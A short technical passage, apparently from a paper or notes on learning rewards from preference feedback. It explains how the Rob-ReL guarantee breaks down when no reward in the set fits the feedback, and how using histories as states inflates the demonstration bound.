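This guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set. Suppose a user says that each matching pair of files is at least as good as each mixed pair. The only per-step rewards that fit all these statements give tabs and spaces the same value. Every difference in return is then 0, so the method would report with complete certainty that consistency doesn't matter.

However, the theorem for Rob-ReL assumes that some reward satisfies every piece of feedback with a margin, and here none does. A designer who finds no such reward should suspect that the state is missing something, although indifference between two options would also leave no margin. Using histories as states would put the true reward back in the set, but the theorem's bound on the number of demonstrations grows in proportion to the number of states. With two actions, 20 steps and a million histories, the main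 factor in that bound is already about six trillion.
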